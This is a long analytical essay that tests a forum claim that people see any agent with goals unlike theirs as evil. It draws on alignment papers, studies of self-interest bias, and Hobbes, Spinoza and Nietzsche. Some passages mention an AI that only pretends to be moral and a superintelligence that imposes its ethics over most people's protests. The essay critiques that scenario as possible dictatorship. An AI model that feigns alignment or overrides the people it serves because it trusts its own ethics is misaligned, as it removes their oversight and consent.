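# Equating one's own goals with the good, and seeing agents with other goals as evil

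## The claim and the judgements it runs together

People tend to assume that what they want is good. Some writers claim that people also regard anyone who wants something else as bad, or even evil. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people use this claim to answer the common worry that future AI systems may have goals that conflict with human ones. They argue that if human goals are often bad, such a conflict might be welcome.

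A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk has long been discussed, stated the claim plainly in response to AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours*, an article from an introductory series on AI safety. The commenter wrote that humanity has a "cognitive blind spot". It always assumes that its wants are good, even when they very clearly are not, and so it sees any entity that does not align with its goals as bad, "perhaps even evil, by definition".

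Those are the commenter's words, not the article's. The article is about the alignment problem, which is the difficulty of making an AI's goals match human intentions. AISafety.info gives several reasons why this is hard: nobody can yet tell what a trained system values, nobody can state human values without leaving something out, and a system trained to act morally may only pretend to. A misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI much smarter than any human, might work against people to reach its own goals. The article presents this as a possible catastrophe but never calls the AI evil. But its wording does give the commenter something to object to. It says in one passage that the AI must value "the right things" and in another that it must value "what we care about", as though they meant the same thing.

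The commenter supports the claim with a thought experiment in which a superintelligence masters all human knowledge and concludes that the teachings of Jesus are the most rational and ethical principles available. It sets out to take wealth from millionaires and billionaires and use it to feed the starving and house the homeless. It tries to dismantle all weapons of war, hold back industry worldwide to protect the climate, and remove national borders. It prefers forgiveness to punishment. The commenter argues that these goals would be radically misaligned with those of the human race, which stockpiles nuclear weapons, believes its own wars are just, and ignores the hungry. The outcome would depend on how powerful the machine was and how violently people reacted, and the commenter recalls that Jesus, who told people to turn the other cheek, was crucified.

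### Four judgements

The commenter gets from "does not align with our goals" to "evil" in one sentence. At least four separate judgements lie along the way:

- Its goals differ from mine.
- Its success would be bad for me.
- Its goals are bad.
- It is evil.

Any of these judgements can be true while the next is false, so each step needs its own premise. "By definition" would make those premises unnecessary, but the phrase makes sense only as a description of how people supposedly think. The commenter cannot mean it as a correct account of "bad", because anyone who says that human wants are very clearly not good must have a standard of goodness other than human wants.

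### Misalignment as a relation

To call an AI misaligned is to say that its goals conflict with those of some person or group. The claim is not very informative unless we know who they are and what the conflict is about. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, a 2022 workshop paper by Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen, illustrates this with the AI that Facebook uses to manage its content. In the paper's example, Americans on the political right would call the system misaligned because it subverts free speech, while those on the left would call it misaligned because it amplifies disinformation. A change that met one complaint could easily aggravate the other. Shareholders may find the same system well aligned with their wish for profit, and Russian propagandists may find it well aligned with their wish for influence. The example is not based on a survey, but it shows that calling a system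 aligned or misaligned does not in itself praise or blame it.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), a longer paper under the same title, measures misalignment as the probability that two agents drawn at random from a population of people and AI systems have conflicting goals on a given matter. In the simplest case, every agent holds one of two incompatible goals. If *a* agents hold one goal and *b* hold the other, out of *n* in all, the probability is 2*ab* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. For 1,000 agents, an even split gives about 0.50, and a split of 900 to 100 gives about 0.18.

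The full measure also accounts for partial conflict and for how much each agent cares. In one worked example, the agents are a customer, a shop and its recommender system. They score 0.09 on groceries, where the system saves the customer time, and 0.42 on household goods, where it leads the same customer to buy clearance items late at night that nobody needs. The inputs are assumed, so the scores illustrate the method and don't measure real shoppers.

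Kierans and colleagues assume in this measure that conflict is symmetric. If a superintelligence is misaligned with humanity, humanity is equally misaligned with it, and the score does not show which of them is in the wrong. They also leave power out of the model. For 1,000 people who agree on everything and one superintelligence that opposes them all, the formula gives about 0.002, which is close to perfect alignment, even though the superintelligence might decide the outcome for everyone. So the fact that an AI is misaligned is not by itself a reason to fear it, nor is a low score a reason to feel safe.

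In the thought experiment, the phrase "misaligned with the human race" obscures how much people differ in which of the superintelligence's goals they share. A hungry person agrees with it about food. A pacifist billionaire agrees with it about weapons but disagrees about wealth. The commenter infers a single set of human goals from collective behaviour, on the ground that actions reveal what people want regardless of what they claim.

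That inference is weaker than it looks, because conduct can be a poor guide to goals. A study of social media feeds reported by Stanford University (2026) found that users engage more readily with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable. A feed that treats engagement as evidence of what users want therefore drifts away from what they care about. Clicking on a post is very different from waging war, but the gap between conduct and goals is, if anything, wider for groups. Two states may each prefer a world without nuclear weapons and still stockpile them out of fear of the other.

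There may not even be a collective goal to reveal. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on whose goals an AI should serve, the economist Anton Korinek and his co-author Avital Balwit cite Condorcet's 1785 observation that in pairwise votes a majority may prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Such a group has no consistent ranking for an AI to match. Korinek and Balwit conclude that a society has at most a partial ordering of outcomes, with near-universal agreement on some questions, such as avoiding human extinction, and none on many others. The commenter can still justifiably make the more modest claim that the superintelligence would conflict with very many people on very many matters.

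### From a difference in goals to evil

Different goals often coexist without trouble, so "its goals differ from mine" does not imply "its success would be bad for me". That conclusion also requires that the goals compete, so that the agent's success deprives me of something I want, and that what I want is in fact good for me. People tend to overlook the second requirement. A recommender system that did not show the late-night shopper any clearance items would frustrate the shopper's wish but leave the shopper better off. In the thought experiment, the billionaire loses a fortune and the homeless person gains a house, so the judgement is true only for the billionaire. The commenter would add that even the billionaire may be better off, since many human goals are short-sighted and self-destructive.

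Moving from "this system is bad for me" to "its goals are bad" requires assuming that whatever is bad for me is bad, all things considered. Few people would defend that premise if it were stated outright. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In their example, two corporations compete fiercely. An AI that wins customers for one seriously harms the other, but society permits this because it regards lawful competition as beneficial on the whole. The rival's AI is bad for the losing firm, but the firm would be wrong to infer that the AI's goals are bad.

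The commenter stipulates that the superintelligence's principles are the most ethical there are. Someone who grants this has to accept that its goals aren't bad, however much he stands to lose, but he may still object to how it acts. Korinek and Balwit point out that a perfect altruist in charge of an AI would solve the problem of social alignment, but that an altruist who misreads what society wants, or doesn't notice that its preferences have changed, becomes a dictator. A being that abolished borders and redistributed all wealth over the protests of most people could be accused of dictatorship even if each of its aims were admirable. The thought experiment assumes an answer to the ethical question of whether it would be right to go ahead.

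The last step, to "it is evil", moves from judging goals to judging the agent that holds them. Calling an agent evil is the strongest moral condemnation of it, and normally implies that the agent wants harm, or knows its act is wrong and does not care. Two examples in Korinek and Balwit happen to differ only in what the agent knows and cares about. In both, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement, and the model increases political polarisation. In one, he did not foresee the effect and is dismayed to learn of it. In the other, he learns of it and carries on. Most people would blame him more in the second case, though few would call him evil even then.

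The superintelligence in the thought experiment has neither mark of evil. It puts compassion and forgiveness first, and by stipulation it is right about what is good. It is misaligned with a large part of humanity and harmful to the interests of some, but its goals are not bad and it is not evil. One such case is enough to refute the idea that misalignment makes an agent evil by definition. It is not evidence for the psychological claim that people actually treat misaligned agents as evil. For that claim, the commenter offers only the allusion to the crucifixion and the remark that nations believe their own wars are righteous.

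### Ethnocentrism

The psychological claim, at least about groups, has a long history in social science. William Graham Sumner, in *Folkways* (1906), defined ethnocentrism as the view of things in which "one's own group is the center of everything" and serves as the standard for rating all others. Sumner popularised the word, though the sociologist Ludwig Gumplowicz had used it in print by 1879. Sumner wrote that each group thinks its own folkways, the customs it develops to meet its needs, are the only right ones. It scorns those of other groups and turns the differences into insults, such as "pig-eater" or "uncircumcised". He reported that Caribs, when asked where they came from, answered that they alone were people.

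Sumner traced this outlook to conflict. A group at war with its neighbours needs peace and discipline at home, so loyalty to insiders and contempt for outsiders develop together. He rejected the outlook himself, writing, "That we are good and others are bad is never true." He selected his cases from a larger mass of ethnographic reports. They show that the attitude occurs in very different societies, but not how strong it is or how many people in each society share it.

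Ethnocentrism supports the part of the commenter's claim about equating one's own goals with the good better than the part about seeing agents with other goals as evil. It is very nearly the assumption that what is ours is right. But Sumner mostly describes contempt towards outsiders, and people can feel contempt for an outsider while thinking that he could improve. The Greenlanders in his account believed that Europeans came to them to learn virtue, and their highest praise for a European was that he was, or soon would be, as good as a Greenlander. People would hardly say this of an agent that wants harm for its own sake. Sumner also writes that early groups counted it a virtue to kill, plunder and enslave outsiders, but that requires only thinking that the victims do not matter. The commenter also treats all of humanity as the in-group, while Sumner's explanation depends on rivalry between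 neighbouring human groups. It is an open question whether the same attitude would arise between a species and a machine.

### The parts that experiments can test

Experiments can test two steps in the claim, the one from "mine" to "good" and the one from "not mine" to "evil". To test the first, a researcher can hold an act fixed, vary only whether the participant gains from it, and see whether the participant's moral verdict changes. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind on self-interest. To test the second, the researcher has to hold the harm and the agent's motives fixed, vary whether the agent shares the participant's goals, and see whether the participant attributes a wish to do harm. The psychologist Roy Baumeister gave the name "myth of pure evil" to a related belief, that wrongdoers hurt innocent people for the sake of hurting them.

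Either result could easily occur without the other. A person may be certain that her own goals are good and regard those who oppose them as misinformed, or simply as people with other interests. The commenter's claim requires both judgements to be common. The further assertion that much of what humanity wants is very clearly not good is a moral judgement, which neither kind of experiment could settle.

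## The view that it is a bias in favour of oneself

People may assume that what they want is good because their own interests distort their moral judgement without their noticing. They show what psychologists call self-interest bias when they judge an act, or the person who performed it, as morally better because they gain from the act. *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020), a review of this research, cites a 1979 experiment in which people paid themselves more than they paid others for the same work and still believed that they had been fair. But they may just have been making excuses for their own conduct, so asking people to judge conduct that isn't theirs is more revealing.

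### Gaining from another person's wrongdoing

In *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, Bocian and Wojciszke (2014) reported three experiments in which people observed someone break a rule or cheat and then judged that person. They said nobody had directly tested the idea that self-interest biases such judgments before.

One of the experiments took place in a university library. When a student arrived with a fine to pay for overdue books, the librarian was randomly assigned either to collect it or to break the rules and waive it. The fines averaged 12 to 15 zloty. A few minutes after the student left, an assistant asked them to fill in what looked like a marketing survey about the library and the dean's office. It included three questions about how honest, fair and proper the staff had been, along with questions about speed and efficiency. On a seven-point scale, students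 whose fine was waived gave an average rating of 6.22, and students who had paid gave 5.30. The two groups together had 40 students, and the difference between them was about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind.

The comparison has a weakness, because the two groups judged different acts. Waiving a fine is kinder than collecting it, and some students may sincerely think that library fines are petty. The two laboratory experiments avoid this problem. In one, participants caught a partner cheating and judged the cheating less harshly if they could win an iPod. The correlation between having something to gain and the moral judgement was 0.39 in one experiment and 0.26 in the other, with 40 people in each. The stronger correlation means that gain accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in people's judgements. With so few people, the weaker correlation,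 taken alone, could be due to chance.

Bocian and Wojciszke considered two reasons why people might judge a cheater less harshly when they gain from the cheating. The gain might put them in a good mood, which makes people judge others more kindly, or it might make them like the cheater, and people tend to think well of those they like. The results supported the second explanation. Seeing a partner cheat lowered participants' mood whether or not they gained, while their increased liking for the cheater statistically accounted for the whole effect of gain on their moral judgement. In the last experiment, the researchers led some participants to dislike the partner beforehand, and for these participants a gain made no difference to their moral judgement. This is stronger evidence than the statistical link, which could also arise if people first decided that the cheating was not so bad and then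 came to like the cheater.

Later work connects the bias more closely to people's goals. Bocian, Myślińska-Szarek and Miazek (2024), in *Hypocrisy moderates self-interest bias in moral character judgments*, found that people who benefited from a hypocrite's wrongdoing judged the hypocrite leniently, though less so than they judged other wrongdoers. They were lenient because the wrongdoing had helped them to attain a goal.

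### Whether people notice the bias and believe their judgements

People could discount the influence of gain on their judgments if they knew about it. Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Unawareness of Self-interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others’ Behavior*, described the library scene to 44 other students and asked how they would have filled in the survey. The students got the direction of the effect wrong, expecting to rate the librarian higher, and to like her more, if she collected their fine than if she waived it. They predicted ratings of 6.11 for collecting it and 5.07 for waiving it, whereas students in the real situation gave 5.30 and 6.22 respectively.

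Bocian and Wojciszke conclude that people are unaware of the bias because they leave their own feelings out when they imagine a situation. The forecasters may instead have wanted to appear principled. In either case, they knew what the rules required of a librarian and assumed they would judge her by those rules.

A person who benefits from someone's cheating might also call the cheat honest without believing it. To test this, Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2016), in *When Dishonesty Leads to Trust*, had 113 participants watch by webcam while another student did ten sums, supposedly without help. The student was working with the researchers, and in half of the sessions she used her phone's calculator for the last six sums. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, either for her alone or for both her and the participant. The participants then rated her morality and played a trust game with her.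 They could give her any part of about ten zloty of their own, the researchers tripled whatever she received, and she decided how much to give back.

Participants who had profited from a woman's cheating rated her 5.70 out of 7, while those who had not rated her 4.34. Those who had profited also trusted her with more money, 7.54 zloty against 5.52. Bocian and colleagues infer that people believe their biased judgements, since they act on them.

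The money is weaker evidence than it seems. The student had cheated the researchers and shared the proceeds, so a participant could think her dishonest and still expect her to treat a partner well. Bocian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have seen her as generous, or as an accomplice. Moral ratings explained the loss of trust after cheating only among participants who gained nothing. Something other than their moral opinion of her may have kept trust high among those who gained.

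### How large the bias is

Small experiments often exaggerate an effect. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) measured the bias in much larger samples while looking for ways to reduce it. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. In two of their experiments, participants typed out tongue twisters and learned that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider" then divided a penalty of £1 between the two. The just decider took 75p from the participant and 25p from the other person, and the unjust decider did the reverse. In two further experiments, participants read short stories about wrongdoers, such as a student who cheats in an exam or a member of parliament who takes bribes. The wrongdoing either served the reader's interests or did not.

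The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones. All ratings are on seven-point scales, and *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual ratings vary).

| What people judged | People compared | Rating if they gained | Rating if they did not | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian who waived or collected a fine (2014) | 40 | 6.22 | 5.30 | about 1.0 |
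| Student who cheated at sums (2016) | 55 | 5.70 | 4.34 | 0.79 |
| Unjust or just decider, first experiment (2025) | about 340 | 4.35 | 3.88 | 0.30 |
| Unjust or just decider, second experiment (2025) | 967 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 0.14 |
| Wrongdoers in two stories (2025) | 644 | 3.10 | 2.73 | 0.39 |
| Wrongdoer in one story (2025) | 628 | 3.36 | 2.97 | 0.25 |

The bias appears in the large samples but is much smaller. The settings may explain part of the decline, since the early participants dealt with someone in person and the later ones sat at a computer. The stories also produced a bias when the gains were purely imagined, which is hard to reconcile with the library forecasts.

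The penalty experiments come closest to showing that people equate their own interests with the good. Participants rated someone who wronged another person for the participants' benefit as slightly more moral than someone who acted justly to the participants' disadvantage. But Lu and colleagues note that the arrangement was somewhat ambiguous, and participants whom the unjust decision favoured also thought it fairer. So they may have failed to recognise the injustice, which would be a more thorough form of the bias than knowingly excusing it.

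### Differences between people and between groups

The bias varies between people, so the LessWrong commenter's claim that humanity "always" assumes its wants are good is too strong. *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments* (Bocian and Miazek, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which 1,473 participants evaluated an unfair decision about money that benefited either them or someone else. The bias was stronger in greedy people and in people who care a great deal about their own interests, and weaker in those motivated by the interests of others. People for whom being moral is an important part of who they are also showed more bias, which Bocian and Miazek did not expect. Perhaps people with a strong need to think of themselves as good also have more need to think of their gains as legitimate.

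Bocian has also helped extend the research beyond personal profit. Researchers have reported the bias in preschool children, and Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found that people assign moral responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. Whether people are biased on behalf of a group matters more for the claim about humanity.

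Bocian, Cichocka and Wojciszke (2020), in *Moral tribalism*, gave Polish and British participants a news story about a pub owner who threw out foreign customers and a prosecutor who dropped the case against him. In one version the owner and prosecutor were the participant's compatriots and the customers were foreigners. In the other the nationalities were reversed. On average, participants did not judge a compatriot more leniently in either the first experiment, with 185 people, or the repeat, with 404. Only people high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is great and that others fail to appreciate it, did so, by about half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment and a third of a point in the second. People who scored low on it judged their compatriot more harshly than the foreigner.

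Simply identifying with one's country, for instance by feeling close ties to its people, did not have this effect once the researchers took collective narcissism into account. This result fits poorly with Sumner's picture of ethnocentrism as the outlook of every group. It suggests that a defensive kind of attachment accounts for much of the bias, at least when the act already looks doubtful.

Two further studies were about real politics. In October 2018, just after the US Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court despite an accusation of sexual assault, the researchers asked 382 Democrats and Republicans whether the decision was moral. Their answers depended heavily on party, and more so among those high in collective narcissism about their party. But the researchers could not assign people to parties at random, so the difference may reflect disagreement about what Kavanaugh had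 done or what a senator owes the public. The other study asked 711 Americans about President Trump's decision to remain an ally of Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Those higher in national collective narcissism tended to judge the decision more moral, especially when the researchers had drawn attention to what the United States gained from the alliance. Participants did not judge on behalf of humanity as a whole in any of the studies, so the results give little indication of how people would judge a non-human rival.

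### An automatic first judgement

Bocian and Wojciszke explain the bias with an idea from *Egocentric Ethics* (2004), a paper by the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Eugene Caruso. On this account, people follow an unwritten rule that "what is good or bad for me is generally good or bad". They first judge an event by how it affects them, quickly and without effort. Because they don't notice themselves making this judgement, it feels like a perception of how things are. They can then correct it by considering how the event looks to others, but that takes time, attention and motivation, so they usually correct it too little.

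In their review, Bocian and colleagues cite several findings that fit this account. Adults, like children, interpret spoken instructions from their own point of view, but they correct themselves more quickly. Adults also make more egocentric errors when they are short of time or have something else to think about, and fewer when they are paid to be accurate. Most of this evidence, though, comes from judgements about what other people know, see or can do, so researchers needed to test separately whether moral judgements work the same way.

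If people need time and attention to correct a self-interest bias, those with less of either should show a stronger bias. Miazek and Bocian (2025) tested this prediction in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, which reports six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants. They used time pressure and a second task that competed for attention. The bias appeared reliably, but neither constraint made it consistently stronger.

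This result counts against the idea that people correct their first judgement whenever they have the time and attention, but it doesn't settle whether that judgement is egocentric. Miazek and Bocian suggest that people probably also need to notice the bias and regard it as inappropriate before they will correct it. That is consistent with the forecasts in the library study, and with an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which explaining the bias to participants in advance removed it. But the revised account is harder to test, because if people seldom notice the bias, their judgements will look the same as if there were no second stage.

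Deliberate thought may also produce some of the bias. In Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites*, the psychologist Piercarlo Valdesolo describes research in which people who could not think the matter over judged their own transgressions as harshly as those of others. He concludes that people construct excuses when they have time. His account implies that distraction should reduce self-serving judgement, whereas Epley and Caruso's implies that distraction should increase it. Miazek and Bocian found no consistent effect in the direction they had predicted. Judging oneself may simply differ from judging someone else, since an observer has less to excuse.

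### Naive realism

An egocentric reaction would do less harm if people recognised it as a reaction. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward argued in 1996 that they generally don't. They called this outlook naive realism and summed it up in three tenets, which an ordinary person might put as follows:

- I see things as they are, and my attitudes and preferences follow from an unbiased view of the facts.
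- Other reasonable people who have the same information and think it over will agree with me.
- If someone still disagrees, he lacks the information, is too lazy or irrational to draw the right conclusion from it, or is biased by ideology or self-interest.

A 2008 study cited in Bocian and colleagues' paper on trust supports the first tenet. People in the study considered their moral judgements almost as objective as facts such as Mars being smaller than Venus, and far more objective than their tastes in music. Someone who regards her moral judgement as fact has little reason to ask whether she would judge the same way if she had nothing to gain.

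Naive realism therefore helps to explain why people feel that their own goals are simply good. It gives less support to the idea that they regard those who disagree as evil, because a person who is ignorant, irrational or biased is mistaken and might change his mind with better information or clearer thinking. The tenets also don't cover someone who knows all the same facts, reasons well and wants something else, which is the kind of agent that people who worry about misaligned AI have in mind.

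### The illusion of moral superiority

Most people also consider themselves more moral than the average person, which might make them confident that their goals are good. This comparison is not necessarily irrational. A person knows a lot about herself and little about strangers, so it makes sense for her to rate the average person cautiously, near the middle of the scale. If she has a high opinion of herself, she will then rate herself above the average person.

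Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, worked out how much of the gap such caution can justify. They asked 270 people to rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and to rate how desirable each trait was. Ten of the traits were moral, such as "honest" and "manipulative". For these, participants' ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 of a point for each additional point of desirability, while their ratings of the average person rose by only 0.21. The difference, about 0.54, is the overall amount by which people put themselves above others.

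To find the justified part, Tappin and McKay first measured how well one person's self-ratings predict the average of everyone's self-ratings. The figure for moral traits was 0.85, which means that people describe their own morality in very similar terms. So someone who sees herself as honest and fair has good evidence that others see themselves the same way. If she used that evidence properly, she would rate the average person only slightly less favourably than herself. Tappin and McKay then worked backwards from her rating of the average person, which was 0.21, to find the self-rating consistent with it. Dividing 0.21 by 0.85 gives about 0.25. Caution therefore justifies a self-rating of 0.25, and they call the remaining distance, from 0.25 up to 0.76, irrational.

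By this measure, over nine-tenths of the moral gap was irrational (*d* = 1.11), and 90 per cent of participants inflated their moral qualities to some extent. They inflated traits of ability, such as "competent", somewhat less. For traits of sociability, such as "warm", caution accounted for the entire gap. People who inflated their ability or sociability tended to have higher self-esteem, but moral inflation was not linked to self-esteem, so its purpose is unclear.

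The calculation shows that people's ratings are inconsistent with each other, but not which ratings are wrong. Tappin and McKay used other people's descriptions of themselves as the standard, not their behaviour. If nearly everyone exaggerates their own honesty, the lower rating of the average person might be the accurate one. Tappin and McKay also point out that it can be prudent to underestimate strangers, since trusting a dishonest person may do more harm than distrusting an honest one. The belief that one is morally superior may also have little effect on conduct. The research reviewed in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* is inconsistent on whether people who hold it behave differently.

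Participants rated the average person slightly favourably, at 4.44 out of 7 for honesty and 3.39 for being manipulative, so people can feel superior to others without thinking them bad.

### From leniency to calling one's own goals good

Together these findings are good evidence that self-interest affects moral judgement and that people tend not to notice this. The claim that people equate their own goals with the good goes further in several respects.

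Most of the experiments measured leniency, and people can be lenient towards conduct they still disapprove of. Participants who profited from the student's use of a calculator still rated her well below a student who had not cheated. Readers rated the wrongdoers in the stories below the midpoint of the scale even when the wrongdoing benefited them. People can also like someone without approving of what that person does. Bocian and colleagues describe research in which young children still liked a partner who got them resources by harming others, although they recognised that this was immoral.

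Dislike also limits the bias, since a gain in the 2014 experiments had no effect on people who already disliked the person responsible for it. If people simply equated "good for me" with "good", it should not matter who brought about the benefit. The bias looks more like loyalty to a helper than approval of whatever serves one's interests.

The conclusions are also limited by the small stakes, which were a library fine, a few dollars, a chance at an iPod or 50 pence. Larger gains might produce a stronger bias, or they might make people examine their motives more carefully. The early participants were mostly Polish students, most of them women. Bocian is an author of all the experiments discussed here that measured self-interest bias, so replications by researchers with no connection to him would be very useful.

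The largest gap between this evidence and the commenter's claim is in what people judged. They judged another person's act or character when money was at stake, and people usually want money for the sake of something else. The commenter's claim is about goals in general, including final goals, which people want for their own sake. In some experiments, people judge whichever rule for dividing money pays them more to be the fairer one. These experiments come closer to the claim because they concern a principle rather than a single act, but a principle about dividing money still differs from a person's view of what is worth wanting in life.

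Final goals raise a further difficulty, since people often want something because they already think it good. A doctor who wants to cure a disease and believes that curing it is good shows no sign of bias. To detect bias, a researcher would have to give people a goal for reasons unrelated to its merits and see whether they came to think it good. This is easy with a library fine but much harder with a religion or a political cause.

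In *Egocentric biases in moral judgments of character and behavior*, Bocian (2026) suggests that these tendencies may not be irrational errors, since they can help people maintain relationships and form alliances. But a judgement can be useful to the person who makes it and still be wrong. The experiments can identify a bias only because they have a standard to compare judgements with. Participants already accept that a student should not cheat and that a librarian should treat everyone alike, so researchers can see when a gain leads them to judge differently. When someone wants a thing for its own sake and calls it good, there may be no agreed rule to compare her judgement with.

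## The view that "good" names what the speaker wants

Some philosophers have held that "good" names what the speaker wants, and that there is no outside standard against which to check her judgement. If they are right, someone who calls her own goals good is not making a mistake. This view is a form of subjectivism, which holds that value judgements depend on the attitudes of the person who makes them.

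A dispute over water shows what the view implies and where its critics disagree. Anna and Ben own farms on the same stream, with Anna's upstream. In a dry summer, the stream carries enough drinking water for both households but can irrigate only one farm's fields. Each wants to save their own harvest. Their goals conflict, so they are misaligned with each other, and each may be tempted to call the other evil.

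### Good and evil as names for desire and aversion

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), starts from how animals move toward some things and away from others. He calls the first small stirrings of these movements appetite and aversion. Whatever a man has an appetite for, he "for his part calleth good". He calls what he hates evil, and what leaves him indifferent vile. Hobbes writes that people always use these words in relation to themselves, and that nobody can derive a common rule of good and evil from the objects themselves. Because bodies change all the time, even one man does not always want the same things, and there is hardly anything that all men want.

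On this view, Anna and Ben both speak truly when she calls it good that the stream waters her fields and he calls it evil. They don't contradict each other, just as two people don't when one says "I am hungry" and the other says "I am not".

Baruch Spinoza argues in his *Ethics* (1677) that "we deem a thing to be good, because we strive for it", and never the other way round. A miser therefore thinks plenty of money is the best thing there is, and an envious man enjoys nothing more than another's misfortune. Spinoza derives this from his theory that everything strives to persist in its own being, and that desire is this striving when a person is conscious of it. On his account, pleasure accompanies whatever increases our power to act, and knowing that something is good is just being aware of that pleasure.

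On Spinoza's view, the doctor who wants to cure a disease believes that curing it is good because she wants to cure it. Most people would say the reverse, and it is hard to see what could settle which explanation is right. A patient may start to want a medicine after learning that it is good for him, but Spinoza can reply that the patient already wanted to live. Spinoza also admits that people sometimes see the better course, approve of it and take the worse. This happens, he says, because a judgement of good is itself an emotion, and a stronger emotion can overpower it. So even for Spinoza, what a person calls good is not always what she most wants at that moment.

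If "evil" means only "what I am averse to", the claim that a misaligned agent is evil becomes trivial and loses most of its force. Ben can call Anna's irrigation channel evil in the same sense as the drought, without accusing her of anything. Hobbes writes that desires and passions "are in themselves no sin", and neither are the actions that come from them until people know a law that forbids them. A man who locks his doors at night shows what he expects of his neighbours, but he does not condemn human nature. On Hobbes's account, the LessWrong commenter's phrase "by definition" is therefore correct only if "evil" carries no moral condemnation.

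Hobbes also doesn't think that enmity requires different values. He says two men become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. Spinoza discusses the same situation with two men called Peter and Paul, but insists that a difference still divides them, because Peter thinks of the object they both love as his and Paul thinks of it as lost. Anna and Ben are in the same position. Each has the goal "my farm gets the water", but "my" refers to a different farm for each of them, which makes the goals incompatible. Spinoza also distinguishes between things that are merely different from us and things that are contrary to us. He holds that something with a nature entirely different from ours can be neither good nor bad for us, and that a thing is bad only so far as it works against us. He would therefore reject the inference from "its goals differ from mine" to "its success would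 be bad for me".

### How private goods lead to a common morality

Hobbes and Spinoza both explain how people who start with private goods can arrive at a shared morality. Hobbes argues that as long as no common power keeps people in check, "private appetite is the measure of good and evil", and the result is war. Nobody can expect to win such a war for long, because people are roughly equal, and even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. So whatever else people want, they want peace, and they must also call good whatever brings it about, such as justice, gratitude, equity and mercy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hobbes recognises no highest good that would make everyone happy. His argument does not need one, since people with different ends can need the same means.

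Some of the rules Hobbes derives apply directly to the stream. People who make peace keep the rights that nobody can live without, and he lists water among them, so Anna must not let Ben's household go thirsty. If people cannot divide a thing, they should use it in common, without limit if there is plenty and otherwise in proportion to the number who have a right to it. If they cannot use it in common either, they should draw lots for the whole or for the first turn. Half the irrigation water each might save neither harvest, so Anna and Ben could take alternate summers and draw lots for the first.

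For Hobbes, neither party may settle a dispute alone, because everyone is presumed to act for his own benefit and "no man is a fit arbitrator in his own cause". He assumes the bias that psychologists later measured, and he offers a way to correct for it. If other people's actions seem too heavy when weighed against one's own, one should swap the two on the scale, so that self-love adds nothing to the weight.

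These rules still need someone to enforce them. Hobbes says that agreements between people who fear being cheated are void, and that nothing is unjust until some power can punish those who break their word. Once such a power exists, "good" has a public measure as well as the private one, set by the sovereign or by an arbitrator whom the parties have agreed to obey.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people are roughly equal. Hobbes imagines a "fool" who asks why he should keep an agreement if breaking it would put him beyond the power of other men. Hobbes replies that nobody can safely count on this, since a man who betrays his allies has to survive on his own strength. That gives Anna, who will need her neighbours some day, a good reason to keep the peace, but it would give the commenter's superintelligence much less reason to do so.

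Spinoza relies less on fear. He argues that people share a nature, so what is really useful to one is useful to the rest, and two who join forces are twice as powerful as either alone. For him the highest good is understanding, above all of God, whom he identifies with nature, and one person can have it without leaving less for others. By this stage of the *Ethics* he has also redefined "good" as what we certainly know to be useful to us, which allows people to be wrong about it. Anna might want all the water and be wrong to call that good, for instance if she will need Ben's help to bring in her crop.

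Spinoza doubts that reason alone can restrain people who compete for things that, unlike understanding, run out, such as irrigation water. He says that everyone wants others to live as he does, and because they all want this, they obstruct one another and "become mutually hateful". So people give up their right to judge good and evil for themselves. The state then decides what is good and evil by common consent and enforces its decisions with threats. Sin, for Spinoza, is disobedience to the state, so it is inconceivable where there is no state.

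Spinoza does not extend this community to other species. He grants that animals feel but says people may use them as they please, because their nature differs from ours. An agent with a very different nature might be just as far outside the common good. In Spinoza's terms, such an agent could not sin even if it were extremely harmful.

### Three objections to crude subjectivism

Hobbes and Spinoza thus differ from crude subjectivists, who hold that "this is good" simply means "I want this". In *Hobbes on Good and Evil*, Craig Ross objects that if "good" means "desired", beating up pensioners may be good and giving to charity may be evil. Hobbes could answer that the attack is good only to the attacker and that the law makes it unjust. But the public standard would then depend on whoever holds power, and a cruel sovereign could presumably make cruelty just.

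The philosopher G. E. Moore raised a different objection early in the twentieth century. If Anna and Ben are each reporting a desire, both reports can be true, and the two of them are not disagreeing about anything. Yet they certainly seem to disagree. A subjectivist can fairly reply that their desires clash, but must then concede that their statements do not.

It also makes sense to say "I want this, but it isn't good". Anna may want the whole stream and admit that she ought not to take it, but the crude definition implies that she is contradicting herself.

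### "Evil" as a name for the enemy

Hobbes treats good and evil as two ends of one scale that everyone uses in the same way. Friedrich Nietzsche argues in *The Genealogy of Morals* (1887) that there have been two scales, each invented by different people.

The book's first essay opens with an attack on what Nietzsche calls English psychologists. In his telling, they believed that people first called unselfish acts good because they benefited from them, and later forgot the reason. The students who rated a librarian as more moral for waiving their fines would fit this theory well. Nietzsche thinks the theory is wrong about the origin. He claims that "good" began with the powerful, who applied it to themselves and everything like them, and that "bad" was an afterthought. He connects the German word for "bad", *schlecht*, with *schlicht* (plain or simple), and says it originally described common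 people, whom the nobles looked down on without much hatred.

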